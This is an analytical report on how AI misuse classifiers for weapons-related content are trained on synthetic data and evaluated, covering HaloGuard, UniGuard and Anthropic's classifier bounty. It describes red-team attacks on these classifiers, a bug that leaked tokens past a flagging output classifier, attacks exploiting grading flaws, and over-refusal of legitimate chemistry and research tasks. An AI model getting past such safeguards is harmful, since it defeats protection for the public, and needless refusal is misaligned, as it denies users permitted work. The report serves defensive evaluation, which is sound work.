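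A company that keeps its training set can retrain quickly after a new attack, trace a mistake to the examples that caused it, and let a reviewer inspect the data the classifier learned from. Deleting the set leaves less to steal, but a newly generated replacement won't contain the same examples or errors. As a compromise, the company could keep the full set encrypted, record who opens it, and give most engineers only the labels, scores and category names. Engineers who investigate individual mistakes would still need to read some of the text.

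## What have outsiders rebuilt from the published descriptions?

Suppose a second library reads how the first one built its privacy classifier and wants its own. It can repeat the method by writing a list of categories, having a model generate examples and training a classifier on them. To show that its classifier performs as well as the first library's, it would need to run both on the same test. Equal scores wouldn't show whether the first library's private examples included questions about fines, because classifiers trained on different examples can score the same. To find that out, the second library would have to recover the coverage of the private data, meaning how much of the range of prohibited content the examples represent.

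Outsiders have repeated much of Anthropic's method for input classifiers. They can't show that they matched its weapons classifiers, because Anthropic has not published the attack prompts it used to test them. No published work appears to recover the coverage of Anthropic's data or independently replicate the method for a weapons domain. HaloGuard comes closest, since three of its 29 harmful policy files cover CBRN weapons.

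### HaloGuard's data and training

Astroware presents HaloGuard as the first open-weight classifier inspired by Anthropic's. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the team kept three elements: a written constitution that determines what the model generates, synthetic training data, and as much care over permitted examples as over prohibited ones. The team changed most of the rest. HaloGuard checks only the user's request, and it covers dozens of harms, whereas Anthropic's published constitution covers one.

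The dataset has 1,259,451 records, about a third of them harmful requests and the rest permitted ones. About 37% of the training records are in English, and the rest are in 46 other languages. In an earlier build, harmless translations made up 65.6% of the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful requests on English benchmarks, so the team capped how many records each language could add to a subcategory.

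The team trained two versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on two Nvidia H100 chips. The final training runs took 8 and 31 hours, or 16 and 62 chip-hours, which would cost about $50 and $190 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The data probably cost far more, because large models had to write the English examples, translate them and check many of the results.

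### Scores on public benchmarks

On seven public benchmarks, the small HaloGuard model averages an F1 of 90.9 out of 100, and the larger one averages 92.1. The best competitor in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters, averages 87.0. The small HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones.

Four of the seven benchmarks come from collections that also supplied real prompts for HaloGuard's generating model to imitate. This overlap probably explains only part of the lead. The small model beats PolyGuard-Qwen by an average of 4.5 points on those four benchmarks and 3.2 points on the other three. The 3.2-point average comes entirely from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, since the two models tie on the remaining two. Some competitors had a similar advantage. For example, WildGuard's developers also made one of the seven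 benchmarks.

Scores also depend on how researchers run the tests. For their UniGuard project, Pham and colleagues tested one of the same competitors, the smallest Qwen3Guard model, and got quite different F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, tested by Astroware | Qwen3Guard, tested by Pham and colleagues | Small HaloGuard, tested by Astroware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.5 | 78.8 | 83.7 |
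| Aegis 2.0 | 85.0 | 76.9 | 87.9 |
| ToxicChat | 65.1 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 85.2 | 95.9 |

Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and the two teams may have counted that label differently. HaloGuard leads on either set of scores, but on OpenAI's benchmark its lead shrinks from 17.2 points to 4.9. HaloGuard's 3.9-point lead over PolyGuard-Qwen in average score is therefore weak evidence that HaloGuard is better.

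The comparison also doesn't show which part of the method helped. The team reports no results for HaloGuard trained without permitted twins, or for the same base model, Qwen3.5, trained on ordinary moderation data. Some of the gain may come from Qwen3.5 itself.

For weapons, the choice of benchmarks matters more than any of this. All seven are general safety tests that mix requests about many kinds of harm, and *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no separate score for CBRN. A classifier could do very well on these tests and still miss most of the questions that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

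HaloGuard also has no output classifier, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. Leaving out this half of Anthropic's system made the data much easier to generate. Astroware needed models to write harmful requests but not harmful answers, which take more knowledge to write and are more dangerous to keep.

The larger model's error rates are uncertain, because *HaloGuard 1.0* contains two versions of them:

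| Model and source of the figures | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Larger model, main summary of results | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Larger model, table of corrected results | 3.5% | 9.6% |

If the main summary is right, the larger model misses less harm but causes slightly more false alarms. If the other table is right, it causes fewer false alarms and misses about as much harm. The abstract also gives a figure of 3.5%, which Astroware says it could not reconcile with the main summary. The company says this in *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, its model card (the page that accompanies a published model), where it also recommends checking the figures against internal logs "before publishing externally".

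### False positives in Hindi and Thai

The small model wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model does only a little better:

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harmless requests flagged, small model | Harmless requests flagged, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
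| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Printed average | | 23.9% | 19.2% |

These rates almost certainly come from PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages, although *HaloGuard 1.0* presents them as an internal evaluation. The printed averages are far below the simple averages of the language groups, but they match when each group is weighted by its number of PolyGuardPrompts languages. The averages for missed harm and F1 also match under this weighting. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai, so the two worst results probably describe just those two languages. That would leave the error rates for Bengali, Vietnamese and the other languages in those groups unknown.

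This also undermines one of the team's checks. The small model has an F1 of 86.1 on both PolyGuardPrompts and the supposed internal evaluation, and the team treats the agreement as evidence from two independent tests. If the two are the same test, the scores had to agree. WildGuard is the largest source of real prompts for HaloGuard's generating model, yet the team considers PolyGuardPrompts a test on unfamiliar material because its developers translated it from WildGuard's collection.

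The English row suggests how much a false-positive rate depends on the test. The small model flags 22.1% of harmless English requests here, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks. It misses only 0.3% of the harmful ones, so the team may have used a stricter threshold.

Astroware blames the high false positive rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful training examples, but in its own figures three other language groups have even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false positives. A shortage would more naturally cause the classifier to miss harmful requests. Astroware describes that problem in one paragraph of the larger model's card, where it reports that the small model missed 52.3% of harmful Indic requests, although the table just above gives 5.8%. The explanation may be left over from an earlier set of results.

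### Correcting the benchmarks

Some of HaloGuard's apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmarks. The team reviewed 1,420 of them against HaloGuard's constitution and judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases, the model wrong in 648, and the other 41 too ambiguous to settle. Among the prompts labelled harmful that the model had passed, the team judged 77% to be harmless, including requests for a joke about men and for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Among the prompts labelled harmless that the model had flagged, the team found the benchmark wrong in only 3% of cases.

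With these corrections, the small model's rate of missed harm falls from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rises from 90.9 to 95.3. Most of the printed examples do look harmless, and the team, to its credit, counted nearly all of the false alarms as real errors. But the corrected score measures how well HaloGuard matches Astroware's definition of harm, rather than other people's definitions as the original score did. One prompt is a question in Spanish about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos. The team calls it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but another reviewer could reasonably disagree.

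The team calls the corrected figures a conservative lower bound, since it reviewed only some of the errors and left ambiguous cases as failures. They are a lower bound only if the benchmark labels were right wherever the model agreed with them. The team reviewed only disagreements, so it would have missed any wrong labels that counted in HaloGuard's favour. A fairer check would have independent reviewers label a random sample of prompts without seeing the model's output, and then rescore every classifier in the comparison.

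### What Astroware released

*HaloGuard 1.0* promises open weights in its abstract and says in its conclusion that the release lets others "inspect the constitution, rerun the pipeline". On the card for the small model, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, Astroware provides the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, code for running the model and the names of its 29 harmful categories. Neither this card nor the larger model's mentions a download of the training data, the full constitution or the code that generated the data. The technical report prints part of the violence policy and brief summaries of the rest.

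With the weights, anyone can test HaloGuard on their own prompts, whereas outsiders can test Anthropic's classifiers only through the company's products. But outsiders can't trace one of HaloGuard's errors to the examples that caused it, or check whether the CBRN files contain sensible distinctions. A drawback of releasing the weights is that an attacker can also try out requests on a private copy.

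A team that wanted to repeat even the training run would find contradictory instructions:

| Detail | Technical report | Model cards |
|---|---|---|
| How the small model was trained | All weights adjusted | LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights |
| Threshold | Separate for each label | One for all categories |
| Threshold behind the small model's results | Not given | 0.65 on one card, 0.50 on the other |

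The report also gives two different figures for the number of packed training sequences, 703,815 and 452,180. None of these differences suggests that the model doesn't work, but an outsider who got different results wouldn't know which setting caused them. Anyone who tested the larger model through the hosted service listed on its card would get an older model with lower scores. The small model's card showed 15 downloads in the previous month, so few people are likely to have checked its results.

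### An uncensored model as the writer

Astroware lost some harmful examples because the models it used refused to translate them. Pham and colleagues avoided refusals in UniGuard by using an uncensored version of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. They wanted a classifier that recognises the same harm in different forms, such as a request, a conversation or the log of an AI agent. In the library's case, a request for a neighbour's loans might become a log in which an agent looks up the loans and emails the list to someone.

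They chose 1,000 cases, ranging from clear to difficult, from four public safety datasets and had the uncensored model write new conversations and agent logs based on them. This produced 8,482 examples, including 5,986 agent logs. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the data. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three tests with agent logs or unfamiliar policies, and its scores on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed.

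A small synthetic dataset can evidently teach a classifier to handle new formats. This doesn't show that the same approach would teach it about new hazards, and Pham and colleagues don't claim it would. Harmful cases were already identified in the public datasets, so the uncensored model only had to present similar cases in another form.

For a weapons classifier, an uncensored model would be a weaker substitute for a developer's helpful-only model. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, and a small open model probably contains less information about specialised hazards than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Pham and colleagues also told the model to keep dangerous details vague or redacted. This makes the data safer to handle, but training data made this way would rarely include the specific details a weapons classifier is supposed to block.

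They acknowledge that their data still contains harmful instructions and recommend warnings and, where needed, access controls. The risk would be much greater with data about weapons, because the researchers might end up with accurate hazardous answers and would probably have less security than a large AI company. Without specialists, they wouldn't know that the answers were accurate.

### Specialists, traffic and private tests

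HaloGuard's quality checks, which don't rely on specialists, can catch a false reference or a refusal, but not a CBRN request that sounds technical and makes no sense to a chemist. An outside team could recruit some people who can spot such errors from universities and biosecurity organisations. It would have more trouble getting help from specialists who work with classified information.

Outsiders also lack the traffic of a large AI service. HaloGuard's false-positive rate of 4.3% on benchmarks can't be compared with Anthropic's rates on live traffic, since safety benchmarks contain many more borderline prompts than ordinary use. Public chat logs are a partial substitute. Astroware, for example, modeled permitted requests near the violence boundary on 5,603 records from WildChat.

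Real conversations can also be much longer than the 1,200 tokens HaloGuard can read at a time. By default, Astroware splits a longer input into overlapping windows, each starting 256 tokens after the last, and flags the whole input if any window seems unsafe. An input of 19,300 tokens, the average in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai conversations, would need 72 windows, each of which could raise a false alarm. The published results include no error rates for inputs split this way.

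A private test set is easier to obtain than traffic, because a team can write one or pay others to attack its classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly competition in which anyone can submit attacks for four days, then the team spends three days retraining the classifier on the successful ones. Rewards depend on how good and how new the attacks are. For attacks that try to steal secrets from an agent, the organisers plant known values in the agent's system and check whether its answer contains them, so made-up secrets don't count. Astroware has not yet published results showing that HaloGuard improves from week to week.

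Even a good private test would not let an outside team compare its classifier with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. An independent organisation could make that comparison by running the same prompts on all the classifiers, without giving the prompts to any of the developers.

### Auditing a classifier from its behaviour

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, developed ways to find out whether a classifier learned from synthetic data without seeing its training set. Their simplest method relies on the distinctive style of model-written text. A classifier trained on such text should be more confident when it sees more of it. The auditor has a language model write $n$ examples with known labels, gives them to the classifier and checks whether its average confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

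$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)_{y_i} > \tau$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $C(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the classifier gives to that label. To set $\tau$, the auditor trains some reference classifiers on only real data and others on data that includes synthetic examples, then picks the value that best separates the two groups. With 200 queries, the method was correct about 87% of the time on average. An auditor who has the classifier's weights can also optimise the queries to make the two groups easier to distinguish.

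Wu and colleagues tested classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam, where real examples are plentiful. An auditor of a weapons classifier would struggle to find enough real examples to train the reference classifiers. The method also uses a confidence score, which HaloGuard provides but a chatbot that only blocks answers does not. Wu and colleagues suggest accuracy as an alternative measure, which an auditor might be able to calculate from blocked and allowed requests.

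The larger problem is that the audit only detects whether a developer used synthetic data, and Anthropic openly says it does. Such an audit is more useful when a developer hides this or when a regulator wants to check a disclosure. The result is a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much the data covers. If one library trained its classifier only on synthetic questions about loans and another only on questions about fines, both could test positive.

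An auditor could adapt the idea by testing a classifier on two sets of prohibited requests on the same subject, one written by a model and one by specialists. If the classifier caught far fewer of the specialists' requests, its training examples probably didn't resemble what specialists ask. If it caught both sets equally well, the training data might still not cover the subject, because a classifier can recognise some hazards it never saw in training.

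## Can synthetic examples be shown to cover expert-level hazards?

Synthetic tests alone probably can't show that synthetic examples cover expert-level hazards. An expert-level hazard is prohibited content that only a trained specialist would know to ask for or could recognise as dangerous. A synthetic test can reveal that a classifier fails on some of this content, but a good score doesn't show that the training data covers it, because the test may leave out the same things as the data. Developers also need questions from specialists, and no developer appears to have published a comparison of how its weapons classifier handles specialists' questions and model-written ones.

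### Categories, wording and depth

A synthetic dataset covers categories if it has examples for every entry in the hazard taxonomy, wording if the examples come in many languages, styles and formats, and technical depth if they include the questions a specialist would ask as well as a layperson's. Developers can check categories and wording by counting examples, but checking depth requires someone who knows which questions are missing.

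A model can fill every cell of HaloGuard's grid of 27 forms and still miss a question that an expert would worry about. For the library's rule against revealing who has borrowed a particular book, it can fill the grid with versions of "Who has *Middlemarch* at the moment?", asked directly, in a role play or as a hypothetical. For the "technical detail" cells, it can ask for the borrower's card number, the time of the loan and the number of renewals. But a librarian would also worry about "Is the large-print copy of *Middlemarch* due back at the village branch this week?" Only one person in the village borrows large-print books, so the answer reveals what she is reading. The question is short and contains no technical terms, and nothing in the grid prompts a model to write it.

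HaloGuard's depth axis describes how much detail a user wants, not how much someone has to know to see the danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that how detailed a taxonomy is limits how complete the coverage can be. A more detailed list for the library might include questions that identify a borrower indirectly, but the generating model would still need to know who reads large print to write such a question about large-print books.

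A classifier can score well overall and still miss many expert-level questions. Suppose a test has 900 basic questions and 100 expert ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the basic questions and 59% of the expert ones has an overall recall of 95%. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a benchmark of refusals in biology, criticises most earlier benchmarks for not separating catastrophic risks from dual-use research, questions close to the boundary and harmless knowledge. A test with graded levels would at least show where recall falls, if specialists assign the levels.

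### When related models write the data and the test

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its own models wrote the training data, the reference answers and the rubrics (checklists made from those answers), then graded the results. Sharma and colleagues also included lists of harmful and harmless topics in the instructions for writing the rubrics, so the rubrics and the constitution rest on the same judgments about what matters.

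This makes the evaluation partly circular. If the generating model doesn't identify a certain kind of question as dangerous, it writes no prohibited examples of it, and the classifier may never learn to block it. If the same model writes the test questions, the test leaves out that kind of question too. Even if such a question gets into the test another way, the reference answers may lack the dangerous detail. The rubric then omits that detail, and the grader has no basis for marking it as harmful.

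Using a different model to write the test helps only as far as the two models have different gaps. Suppose specialists could list 100 kinds of dangerous question, and the generating model knows 80 of them. The classifier catches those 80 and misses the other 20, so its true recall is 80%. The model that writes the test also knows 80 kinds and writes one question of each:

| Who writes the test | Test questions from the 20 missed kinds | Measured recall |
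|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0 of 80 | 100% |
| A related model that shares 12 of the 20 gaps | 8 of 80 | 90% |
| An unrelated model whose gaps fall at random | About 16 of 80 | About 80% |

Real models are probably closest to the middle row. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so weapons knowledge missing from one model is often missing from another. Knowledge that specialists keep secret would be missing from all of them. A second generator is still worth using because it is inexpensive and a fall in recall would reveal a real gap. OpenAI did part of this by using an unfamiliar attacker model for half of one set of test prompts. But if recall stays the same, the developer can't tell whether the data is good or the two models have the same gaps.

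### How a rubric scores an answer

Sharma and colleagues built a rubric for each test question from five answers by helpful-only models. A language model picked out the key phrases in each answer and grouped them by topic, usually into 8 to 18 topics. Another step merged the five lists into one rubric of the points the answers shared. To grade an attack, the pipeline decoded any encoded answer into plain English and counted the topics it covered. To succeed, an attack had to cover at least two topics and about a quarter of the usual number. A model then made the final decision, using the question, the answer and the rubric results. The earlier red-teaming programme required half the usual number and had no such final step.

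A rubric for a harmless question, such as how to reattach a loose page in an old book, might have 12 topics. If a typical model answer covers eight, two are enough. An answer that says only to choose a suitable glue and press the page flat could get two points, although most people would guess that much. A book conservator might describe a much better method that none of the five model answers mentioned, and get no points. The model that makes the final decision might correct the first score but would be less likely to correct the second, because it relies on the same rubric.

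The rubric measures how closely an answer resembles a helpful-only model's answers, but doesn't check whether any of them are correct. If all five reference answers contain the same error, an answer that repeats it earns a point. This is a serious weakness for expert-level hazards, since an answer can be dangerous because it improves on what the model usually writes.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had difficulty separating harmless knowledge from information that someone could act on, and that it may have erred in both directions. Their instruction to the rubric-writing model to leave out general knowledge evidently wasn't enough. They also found that long answers could collect points through length alone. Separating the point count from the final decision made the pipeline less likely to mark answers as harmful when the team had read them and judged them harmless.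 Rubric scores can still show that one classifier lets through much less than another, but they are poor evidence about content missing from the reference answers.

### False alarms on graduate-level chemistry

The clearest published results on specialist material come from harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on the chemistry questions in two public tests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test.

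The team also tested 1,000 conversations from ordinary users in WildChat that a model had classified as chemistry-related, half of them single-turn. The guarded model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general Claude.ai traffic. The team describes these conversations as harmless, but it published a selection prompt that checks only whether they are about chemistry, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

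Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, citing their finding that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of robustness. The constitution may also have contributed. Almost every entry in its list of harmless chemistry begins with "explaining", "describing" or "discussing", and a model that works from such entries will mostly write introductory material. The prohibited entries concern practical, technical work, so a classifier trained on both could learn to treat technical detail as a sign of harm. To test this, Anthropic could add permitted examples at graduate level, retrain the classifier and see whether false alarms fall.

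The GPQA figure shows that the classifiers put the boundary in the wrong place for advanced chemistry. It can't show how many expert-level hazards they miss, because a test made up of harmless questions has no hazards to miss. These two invented classifiers would get the same result:

| Classifier | Harmless graduate-level questions flagged | Expert-level hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict about advanced chemistry | 26% | 95% |
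| Reacts to technical vocabulary | 26% | 30% |

Both classifiers inconvenience chemists equally often, but the first stops nearly everything dangerous, while the second lets through most hazards, especially those in plain language. Only a test with both harmless and hazardous specialist questions can distinguish them.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for AI agents that do biological research. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work. The benchmark tests agents rather than trained classifiers, but the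 results show that a cautious system can refuse many legitimate research tasks and still miss many hazardous ones.

### What a test without misses can rule out

Suppose a classifier misses a share $p$ of all prohibited questions. The chance that it catches every one of $n$ independent test questions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

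For large tests, this is close to $3/n$, so 300 questions without a miss give the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

With four questions and no misses, the bound on the miss rate is 53%. A classifier that misses half of all prohibited questions would catch all four in one test out of 16. HaloGuard has on average fewer than four test records per subcategory, so even a perfect score would be very weak evidence about any one subcategory. Only prohibited records can reveal a miss, and if the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, about 3,660 of its 10,451 records are prohibited. Lowering the bound to 1% for each of just 1,000 prohibited subcategories would take about 300,000 test questions.

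Recall for CBRN as a whole is much easier to measure. If the prohibited test records were split equally among HaloGuard's files, the three CBRN files would have about 380 between them. If the classifier caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.8%, so Astroware could probably give a meaningful CBRN recall figure on its own synthetic test.

These bounds assume that each question is a separate trial, but test sets often contain many versions of one idea. *BioDisclose* (2026), which presents a benchmark for biomedical safety, gives each item a code for its domain, scenario, type of attack and variant. The benchmark's confidence intervals then treat items from the same scenario as related. A common approximation shows how much this matters:

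$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions of each scenario, and $\rho$ describes how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). A test might have 300 questions, made from 30 scenarios with ten versions each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent questions, and a perfect score gives a bound of about 5%. If $\rho$ is 1, it is equivalent to 30 independent questions, and the bound is nearly 10%.

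A larger problem is that the bound applies only to the kind of question in the test. Suppose one in ten of a dangerous user's questions requires expert knowledge, the generating model never writes such questions, and the classifier misses all of them. The classifier could still catch all 300 synthetic questions, which would give a calculated bound of 1% when the true miss rate was 10%. Writing another 10,000 questions with the same model would only make the misleading bound look more precise.

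### Why production logs mostly reveal false alarms

Real traffic includes questions that no generating model thought of, so a developer might hope to find misses there. How well this works depends on how rare harmful requests are. Assume, purely for illustration, that one exchange in 100,000 is prohibited, and that the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Ten million exchanges then divide as follows:

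| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 80 | 20 |
| Permitted | 5,000 | 9,994,900 |

Reviewers would find all the false alarms by reading the 5,080 flagged exchanges. The 20 misses are among almost ten million unflagged exchanges, or about one in 500,000. Reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million of these at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

They would learn almost nothing about recall from a smaller sample. If they read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found no misses, the upper bound would be 0.03% of unflagged exchanges, or about 3,000 misses in the full traffic. With 80 catches and 3,000 misses, recall would be below 3%.

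User reports add to the imbalance, because people may complain when a harmless question is blocked but have every reason to keep quiet when they get a prohibited answer. Reviewers could save effort by reading exchanges that scored just below the threshold, where ordinary misses are likely to be. But an expert-level hazard that is missing from the training data may score as low as a cooking question, and reviewers without specialist training might not recognise it even if they read it.

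### Questions from specialists

The most direct check is to have specialists write questions without seeing the constitution or the training data, and to keep those questions out of every later training set. If the specialists also record what makes an answer dangerous, people can grade the answers without a model-written rubric.

Experts can identify hazardous prompts that a model fails to refuse. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the company Nemesys Insights selected 120 biology prompts, excluding any that appeared word for word in the public WMDP test. Three specialists "blind-scored" the answers, which presumably means they did not know where the answers came from or how the others had scored them. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts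 it definitely should not answer.

The assessment gives this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that experts had marked about 72 prompts. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate on such prompts was probably between 50% and 72%. The test measured whether the model answered and did not isolate a misuse classifier, so it doesn't show how well synthetic training data works. Its 120 prompts were enough to reveal a large problem, but proving that a problem is absent takes many more. Removing exact copies of public questions also leaves reworded ones, which a developer's training data may contain.

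Expert tests are also harder to run when the question itself is hazardous. For their red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues chose ten CBRN questions that weren't dangerous to share. This was sensible with hundreds of outside participants, but it excluded questions that would reveal something only a specialist knows. Developers would have to test those in a secure setting, where few people could check the results.

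Specialists can also estimate how much their own lists leave out. Suppose two librarians independently list questions that would identify a borrower. One lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second librarian found half of the first one's questions, so her 30 are probably about half of all such questions, which suggests a total of 60. They have listed 50 between them, so about ten are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The estimate will be too low if both experts think of the same obvious questions, as specialists with similar training often would. Even so, a small overlap between two experts' lists would be a clear sign that the data needs more work.

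### Planted shortcuts

Developers can also look for shortcuts, which are features that predict a label in the training data without being the reason for it. HaloGuard, for example, initially tended to treat non-Latin script as harmful. To test for a shortcut, a developer alters the suspected feature, keeps the meaning the same and checks whether the score changes. The GPQA result suggests testing technical vocabulary. A developer could rewrite harmless graduate-level questions in plain language and obvious prohibited ones in technical language. If the scores change with the vocabulary, the classifier is using it as a shortcut.

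A test that finds no shortcut may be too weak to find one. To check this, the library could plant a shortcut in a spare copy of its classifier by training it on data in which 90% of the prohibited requests, and hardly any of the permitted ones, end with "please". The test should flag this copy and pass a second one trained on data in which "please" is equally common under both labels. If it does both, a clean result for the real classifier is stronger evidence that the classifier has not learned a shortcut.

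Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, apply a related principle to a harmless task, deciding which office should handle a letter from a court. Before they open any held-out data, they check the model's mechanism with tests that a broken version would fail. For example, listing the offices in a different order must not change the choice. Testing the mechanism first keeps the held-out documents a fair test, because developers don't adjust the model after seeing its results on them.

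Passing such tests does not show that a classifier's decisions are right. The first version that Antunes and colleagues trained on real legal documents agreed with the existing language-model classifier on 91% of held-out documents, but mistakes that both classifiers make count as agreement. The team has left a full evaluation on real data to another paper. For a weapons classifier, shortcut tests take few resources and can show that a good score comes from a shortcut, but they won't identify a hazard that nobody thought to include.

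### Benchmarks built from a task hierarchy

A benchmark can organise its questions by what a malicious person would have to do, as well as by topic. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests what AI agents can do in biology, recommends matching tasks to the steps of a path to harm, so that the combined results show how far along the path a model could get. It also calls for human baselines, which show how much a model adds to what people can already do.

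The most detailed public description of such a hierarchy is in three December 2025 papers on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain that ten biosecurity experts helped to divide the subject into 9 categories and 27 smaller elements, then identified 117 tasks. The tasks include practical and organisational work as well as biology. The team restricts the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a plan.

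Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote questions that someone might ask while working on each task. At least three people, including an expert, worked on every task, and five, including two experts, worked on those where the experts thought AI could help most. The group included non-experts because many potential attackers would lack training and would ask questions much like those of harmless beginners. The group wrote 2,991 questions. The researchers kept 1,361 after removing those that were easy to answer without AI, duplicated others or weren't specific to biological attacks, among other reasons.

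To build the finished benchmark, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts linked to this structure (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*). The prompts came from web-based writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks. The team removed duplicates, checked quality and kept prompts that could show whether a model gives more help than existing sources do, which left 1,010. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which people evaluated one leading model's responses.

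With such a hierarchy, a developer can choose the level at which the numbers are large enough to mean something. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the miss rate if a classifier caught every prompt, assuming that the prompts are independent, evenly distributed and all ones it should block:

| Level | Average prompts per unit | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 1,010 | 0.3% |
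| Category | 112 | 2.6% |
| Element | 37 | 7.7% |
| Task | 8.6 | 29% |

A hierarchy also shows whether misses cluster. Suppose a classifier missed 30 of the 1,010 prompts, or 3%. If the misses were spread across 30 different tasks, someone seeking help would still be blocked on most questions about each task. If they all belonged to three or four tasks, the classifier would offer almost no protection for those tasks. Ackerman and colleagues similarly argue that a model that answers only a quarter of the questions on a knowledge test may still be dangerous if those answers together explain how to complete one task.

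The benchmark covers only bacteria and was designed to measure how much a model helps, not to test classifiers. To use it for classifiers, developers would first need experts to decide which prompts their own rules prohibit, because some may be close to legitimate research. They would also have to keep the prompts out of their training data, or the test would no longer be independent.

Even a perfect score would not show that the hierarchy is complete. Ackerman and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts have to rely on past cases and deduction, and an attacker may find a route that none of them considered.

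## What have human red teamers and government specialists found?

Unlike a benchmark with fixed questions, a human attacker can change a request after seeing what the classifier blocks. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its weapons classifiers in several programmes, and government institutes have tested the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. These exercises test a whole system, including the guarded model, the thresholds and the software connecting them. A successful attack may therefore reveal a gap in the training data or a fault that no training example could fix.

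### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues ran their first programme through HackerOne, which organises rewards for people who find security flaws. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). This estimate is based on usage logs and participants' own reports, which may have made it too high.

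The participants had to find one approach that worked on ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if its rubric score was at least half the average for a helpful-only model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required the same level of detail as a helpful-only model's answer, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The classifiers were the strict prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so some of this robustness depended on a refusal rate too high for any product. On a random tenth of the programme's prompts, adding both classifiers to a refusal-trained model lowered the share of harmful answers from about 14% to 0.5%.

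One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but this was because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Better training data would have made no difference, because the classifier had already detected the content. Most of the other high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were graded as much more helpful than they were.

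The programme was a better test of whether disguised questions could get past the classifiers than of whether the constitution covered all the relevant hazards. Because the questions were fixed, participants spent their time looking for new ways to ask the same ten. They could hardly have discovered a hazard missing from the constitution unless one of those questions happened to concern it. The questions also had to be safe to share, so they may not represent the most sensitive expert content.

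Success varied a lot between questions. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Uneven training data could explain this, but so could differences in how easily someone can ask each question in general terms. Anthropic could check whether the easiest questions have the fewest similar examples in the training data.

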